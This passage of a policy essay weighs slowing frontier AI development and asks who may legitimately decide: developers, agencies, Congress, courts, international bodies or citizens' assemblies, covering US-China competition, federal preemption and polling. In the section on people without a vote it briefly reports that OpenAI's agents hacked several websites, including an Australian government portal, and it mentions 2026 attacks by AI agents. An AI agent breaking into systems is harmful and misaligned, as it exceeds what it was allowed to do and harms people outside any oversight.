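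The bill was unlikely to pass when Sanders and Casar introduced it. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill, and he has promised to "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Amodei also opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build it first. Yet in February he had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The two statements are compatible, but they leave unclear whether he would support a full stop that every country joined.

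### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments would then shape the rules for AI and could use the best models to automate repression.

The AI Futures Project replies that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. It says much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American discoveries. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies would advance at only a third to two-thirds of their present speed without new American work to copy.

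Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by six months and then slow to half speed. If the Chinese companies stay at full speed, they catch up in 12 months. If they slow to three-quarters speed because there is less to copy, they catch up in 24 months. Chinese companies do copy, but nobody has measured how much an American slowdown would slow them, so any estimate of how long the slowdown could safely last is a guess.

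Theft of models could also change the result, because American companies can't yet keep out the best government hackers and China might obtain a new model soon after its developer trained it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the American lead might even grow. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against unauthorised copying. These measures could give the US more time, but they make it harder to persuade China to slow down too. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

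American companies might also move their research to another country. They could relocate staff fairly quickly, but not their largest data centres. Congress could apply the same rules to any company that sells AI to Americans, but this would not stop a foreign developer that did not need American customers or chips.

### Secret research and late laws

A slowdown could also make research less visible to outsiders. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The most capable models would then stay inside companies, where outsiders know least about them. All four of the AI Futures Project's options therefore cover internal work and depend on auditors who can see it. A commenter on the project's post pointed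 out that the only demonstrated example of such access, METR's at Anthropic, was voluntary and that the company could withdraw it. Congress would have to make access compulsory, as it is for bank examiners.

The group says the government could require pacing almost immediately. Another reader replied that no existing statute clearly allows it, and estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. That would put the rules between 2030 and 2032, after most of the group's forecasts for automated coding. Congress has passed emergency laws within days, but usually after a disaster. Legislators could shorten the wait by drafting a bill now and writing the essential duties into the statute, so that they could apply before an agency writes its rules.

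### When the pause ends

If companies kept buying chips during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. Suppose the industry's computing power triples each year and a pause lasts two years. Companies would then have nine times as much computing power as when they stopped. If training also became three times as efficient each year, developers could train a model with 81 times the effective computing power as soon as the pause ended. They would make two years of progress in the time it takes to train one model, just when safety researchers most needed development to go slowly.

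There is no AI example to check this against. The danger would be greatest after a long international pause, but the AI Futures Project expects that the United States could slow down alone for only about a year. At the same rates, a slowdown of that length would lead to a ninefold jump. A government could reduce the jump by letting companies increase the size of their training runs in steps, with tests at each one. It could also limit the number of chips. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Less computing power would then accumulate, but the halt would also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

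### Who gains from a slower race?

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size would keep small competitors out. A pause that covered everyone would also stop newcomers from improving their models. But if the rules cover only the leading companies, smaller ones can catch up with the help of published safety research. Those smaller companies could then become the dangerous ones, so the law would have to cover them as they approached the frontier.

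A slowdown also delays the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a year's delay. Under any of the AI Futures Project's options, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and even under a complete pause, more computing power would go to those models. The loss to patients depends on how much more a new model could do for medicine than wider use of the old ones, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

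## Who should decide, and what makes the decision acceptable?

Slowing AI down would delay treatments for some people and might save others from a disaster. Better data would help predict both effects, but it can't settle how much risk to accept for how much benefit, or who should bear that risk. Somebody has to choose, and many people will live with a choice they think is wrong. Philosophers call a decision-maker legitimate if it has the right to make such a choice for others. Some philosophers base that right on good results, and others on fair procedure.

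### Good results and fair procedure

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gave the best-known account that bases legitimacy on results. He argued that an authority is legitimate over a person if following its instructions, rather than their own judgement, would help that person do better at what they already have reason to do. For instance, a patient who wants to recover has reason to take the dose the doctor sets instead of guessing. Such authority can vary from person to person. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety.

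An AI developer could claim the same exemption, since it knows more about its models than any official. But the reasons that count for Raz include duties to other people, and a company under commercial pressure may judge those duties badly however much it knows. Raz also recognised that an authority can coordinate people who can't coordinate on their own. If two rival companies would both release a model too early, a regulator can improve matters by making both wait. The regulator doesn't have to understand the models better than the companies do, as long as it is right that early release is dangerous.

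Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) bases authority on procedure. People disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes, and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. Anyone who imposes their own view on others therefore treats them as inferiors. If everyone has an equal vote, people can see that the law treats them as equals, and the losing side has a reason to obey a law it opposes. Christiano thinks a majority loses this authority if it takes away other people's votes or basic liberties.

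The main difficulty for Christiano's view is that voters can choose a disastrous policy in a fair vote. The difficulty for Raz's view is that people disagree about which results are good, and therefore about who would achieve them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund put this objection to the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the values built into AI should come from fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, and that this doesn't require finding the one true morality first. He considers three sources for these principles: beliefs that many cultures share, such as human rights; principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society; and voting. Safety standards raise the same problem, because reasonable people accept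 different amounts of risk. Seth Lazar, in *Power and AI* (2022), asks what people use power for, how they use it and who has the right to hold it. A company could use its control of AI carefully and for good ends and still have no right to decide for everyone else.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five practical tests. On Raz's account, a decision-maker must be competent, meaning informed and unbiased enough to choose better than the people it directs. On Christiano's account, it must treat people equally, giving a comparable say to everyone bound by its decisions and deciding similar cases alike. Because every decision-maker is fallible, people also need accountability, meaning someone can demand reasons and remove a bad decision-maker. They need a right to contest a particular decision, since the person it harms may know something the decision-maker missed. Finally, the decision-maker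 should be able to reverse mistakes, both to improve results and to be fair, because an irreversible decision denies a say to everyone who comes later.

The tests can conflict. For example, a long appeal protects a developer from a mistaken order but may leave a dangerous model running in the meantime. The table gives a rough judgement of six possible decision-makers.

| | Competence | Accountability | Equal treatment | Right to contest | Reversal |
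|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High on their own models | To owners and customers | Poor for outsiders | Almost none for outsiders | Quick, unless others hold copies |
| Expert agency | Depends on staff and access | Through elected politicians | Good if it follows public rules | Good if courts can review it | Fairly quick |
| Legislature | Low on technical detail | Elections | Equal votes, unequal influence | Hearings, then the next election | Slow |
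| Courts | High on procedure, low on AI | Published reasons and appeals | Good between the parties | Good for those who can sue | Slow |
| International body | Depends on what states share | Weak, through governments | Poor for small states | Mostly for governments | Very slow |
| Citizens' assembly | Low at first, better after briefing | Weak, since nobody can vote members out | Equal chance of selection | Weak | Easy if it only advises |

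### Six candidates at their best and worst

Developers can act fastest, because a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own machines while a regulator is still reviewing the first report. But developers are least acceptable as judges when the harm falls on outsiders, who can't vote out a company's board and usually hear about a decision afterwards. OpenAI argues that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, yet its blueprint would leave the decision about each release to the developer.

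An expert agency can combine technical knowledge with public authority. OpenAI notes that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons specialists that no company can replicate. But an agency can lose its independence without outsiders knowing. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report about the Commerce Department, which could block models under the FRONTIER Act. The department's agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events doesn't prove otherwise. But if the department handled a dangerous AI model in the same way, the public couldn't tell whether it had transferred the case routinely or as a favour to the company.

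Fair treatment of companies also depends on which powers an agency uses. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, officials can act against a model under old laws that weren't written for AI, without giving the company due process, meaning notice and a fair chance to respond. The Institute calls this a serious problem.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk a country should accept, because voters can remove their members, as they did in November 2026. Voters also elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to the House, where he wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

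A legislature's worst failure is often inaction. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Influence is also less equal than votes. California has about 67 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of US senators. In August 2025, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules.

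Courts have to hear both sides and give reasons, so even a small company can make the government explain itself. But they can only decide cases that someone is entitled to bring. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough to sue for damages in federal court, though people can sometimes seek an order to prevent harm that is imminent and substantial. A developer can easily show an injury if the government has blocked its model, but a member of the public who faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in an AI catastrophe may not be able to. Courts therefore tend to hear more complaints about excessive caution than about excessive risk.

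International bodies can deal with dangers that cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries, and governments that distrust one another can rely on the same inspectors. But the agency can do little by itself when a powerful or determined state refuses to cooperate. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to the leading AI developers.

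A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members don't need campaign money or a career in politics. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but the government and parliament then weakened or dropped many of them.

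An assembly can also reach a different answer from the public by chance. If 55% of the public would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 100 still has about a 13% chance of containing a majority against it. In Ireland the whole electorate made the final decision, which protected the country against this risk.

A country can divide the decision among several of these bodies. The legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and which companies the law covers, and ask an assembly for advice when the public is divided. An agency could choose and update the tests, and courts could hear objections. Developers would still supply much of the evidence. The danger is that each body may wait for another to act first.

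### Washington or the states?

In the United States, the dispute over who should decide is largely about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The democratic argument for preemption is reasonable. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so if California has the strictest rule, they will probably follow it everywhere. Californians, about 12% of Americans, will then have decided for people who can't vote there. But if Congress blocks state laws without imposing duties of its own, it leaves the decision to the developers.

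A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November of that year, President Trump called for one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes. The following month, he signed an executive order that aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A draft of the order criticized state legislatures for introducing more than 1,000 AI bills and singled out laws in Colorado and California, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

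A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The draft order therefore proposed a Justice Department task force to act against state AI laws, and the final order told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast reported in June 2026 that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts. It had also met resistance from both parties. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to a related attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws.

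The June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from legislating on how companies develop AI for three years, while letting them regulate its use. In exchange, developers would have new federal duties. The freeze had caused trouble for Representative Trahan before she published the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that within two weeks 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) had asked Congress to remove the freeze. They warned that it would restrict their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly.

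Accounts differ on how much existing law the draft would have displaced. Broadband Breakfast says it would have stopped states from legislating on how AI systems are built. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it wouldn't have overridden laws such as Illinois's. In the same article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further.

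Trahan's later version would be a floor, because it would displace only state laws less strict than the federal law. This protects people in states that want more caution, but it doesn't help voters elsewhere who dislike California's influence. It can be hard to say which law is stricter. Suppose federal law requires companies to report a wide range of incidents within 72 hours, while a state requires reports within 24 hours but only if someone has died. The state's deadline is stricter, but its law covers fewer incidents. A court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

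OpenAI proposes a federal law that would build on the three existing state laws and preempt any state law on the same frontier risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because the states develop the rules and the federal government adopts them. States would still make their own laws on matters such as electricity and the protection of young people. OpenAI credits the states for experimenting, but its plan would end their experiments on frontier safety, including any that turned out to be better than the federal law.

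Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it would limit preemption to the safety functions that the federal law covers. These conditions would keep Congress from replacing state laws with weaker ones, but legislators have no reason to judge a law's strength by one company's proposal.

ARI would instead allow preemption only under a federal law with mandatory standards set by the government. States would keep their full powers until Congress had enacted and implemented such a law, and courts would resolve any doubt in the states' favour. Companies that complied with federal law could still be sued. Implementation must come first because a new regulator may need years to hire examiners, and a law that displaced state duties on its first day would leave a gap until then. ARI's approach would best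 preserve the ability to correct a mistake, though developers would face overlapping rules for longer.

### What voters said and what pollsters asked

Polls have fairly consistently found that Americans want AI regulation. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or faster development, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose faster development.

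Gallup's question mentions a delay, which makes the answers more informative, but doesn't specify its length. Someone who would accept a month's delay and someone who would accept ten years would both choose the rules. Both surveys predate the 2026 attacks by AI agents, so opinions may have changed.

The exit polls of November 2026 are more recent, but they mix AI with data centres. According to Crowell & Moring, one found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction could give the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which draws on interviews with thousands of voters, reports that most of them thought AI did more harm than good.

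A majority also means less when voters can call many issues important. In the same exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When asked for the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second. The election wasn't a referendum on AI, though many voters cared about it.

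Voters decided directly on data centres, approving 40 of 41 measures that restricted them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The count includes a Kansas measure on a type of battery storage. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were bans while others dealt with zoning or permits. Cato, a libertarian think tank, generally opposes AI regulation, but it is right that these local votes don't amount to a national ban.

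Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo questioned 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, as did 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology, but this doesn't prove that data centres changed their votes.

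A poll can show that a worry is widespread, give legislators a good reason to hold hearings, and refute a politician's claim that the public wants no rules. But it can't give officials the power to block a model, because respondents have made no binding decision and nobody can hold them responsible for it. A poll is also a poor guide to choices such as whether to use audits or licences, since few respondents have had a reason to compare them. Elections do confer power, and the new Congress may use it to regulate AI, but its members will still have to defend the details of any law they pass.

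Deliberation can produce more considered opinions, but the AI examples so far are small or narrow. In early 2024, Belgium's government invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI. A purely random group of that size has about a 5% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population, so organisers usually also select for age, region and education.

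In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a much larger forum on generative AI, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. In both cases a company chose the question. Participants could say how an AI system should behave, but nobody asked them whether the company should build a more powerful one. An assembly that had to weigh a year's delay in AI development against faster medical research would tell legislators more about the choice they face.

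### People who have no vote

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, but an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere. American AI development has already affected some people abroad, who don't elect the officials who oversee American AI companies. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal.

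The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, in principle, everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. Critics object that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. The objection is weaker for a technology that could endanger everyone, but a worldwide vote on each new model would be unworkable. Governments could instead warn foreign victims promptly, let them claim compensation and agree on common rules by treaty.

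People in the European Union already have some influence over AI developers, because companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million residents. The EU can fine an American developer that breaks its rules, and the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Small countries have no comparable power, because a developer could stop selling there. Even in the EU, enforcement can't fully protect people from a model that a company keeps for its own staff or never sells in Europe.

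The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. When they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" because America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the November talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing models before release and keeping humans in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

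Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to China's account, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Earlier that day, Trump had told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" at the same summit.

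The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can negotiate faster than 190 countries can, and their governments have the most relevant information. But Australia wouldn't learn from an alert sent from Washington to Beijing that AI agents had broken into its portal. Other countries would have to trust the two governments to consider their interests, and China's government isn't accountable even to its own citizens through competitive elections.

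Broader bodies are still weak. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member state, but neither can impose duties on developers. Many governments also aren't ready to enforce an agreement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its contributors come from Chinese technology companies and foreign universities, among other places, and it doesn't cover military AI.

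In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency whose power would come from the supply of chips. The agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certified system couldn't import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project with companies, and thinks this could be more legitimate than a project run by one company or one state.

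The chip rule would be easier to enforce than a promise, but it would give the most power to the few countries that make chips. A poor country that joined because it needed chips would have had little choice. Giving such countries a seat and a vote in the agency, along with a share of the benefits, would make the arrangement fairer. Belfield would have the agency promote access to AI as well as police it. The agency would lose much of its power if the most capable models became cheap to train.

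The most explicit demand for public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept it under those conditions with people who would never accept it.

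The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement. If every country had to consent, one government could block a technology that most people wanted, which would violate the equality that Christiano defends. If American consent were enough, about 96% of the people at risk would have no say. A treaty that required approval by a large majority of countries, representing a large majority of the world's population, would avoid both problems. But it would still rely on governments to speak for their people, including governments that don't consult them.
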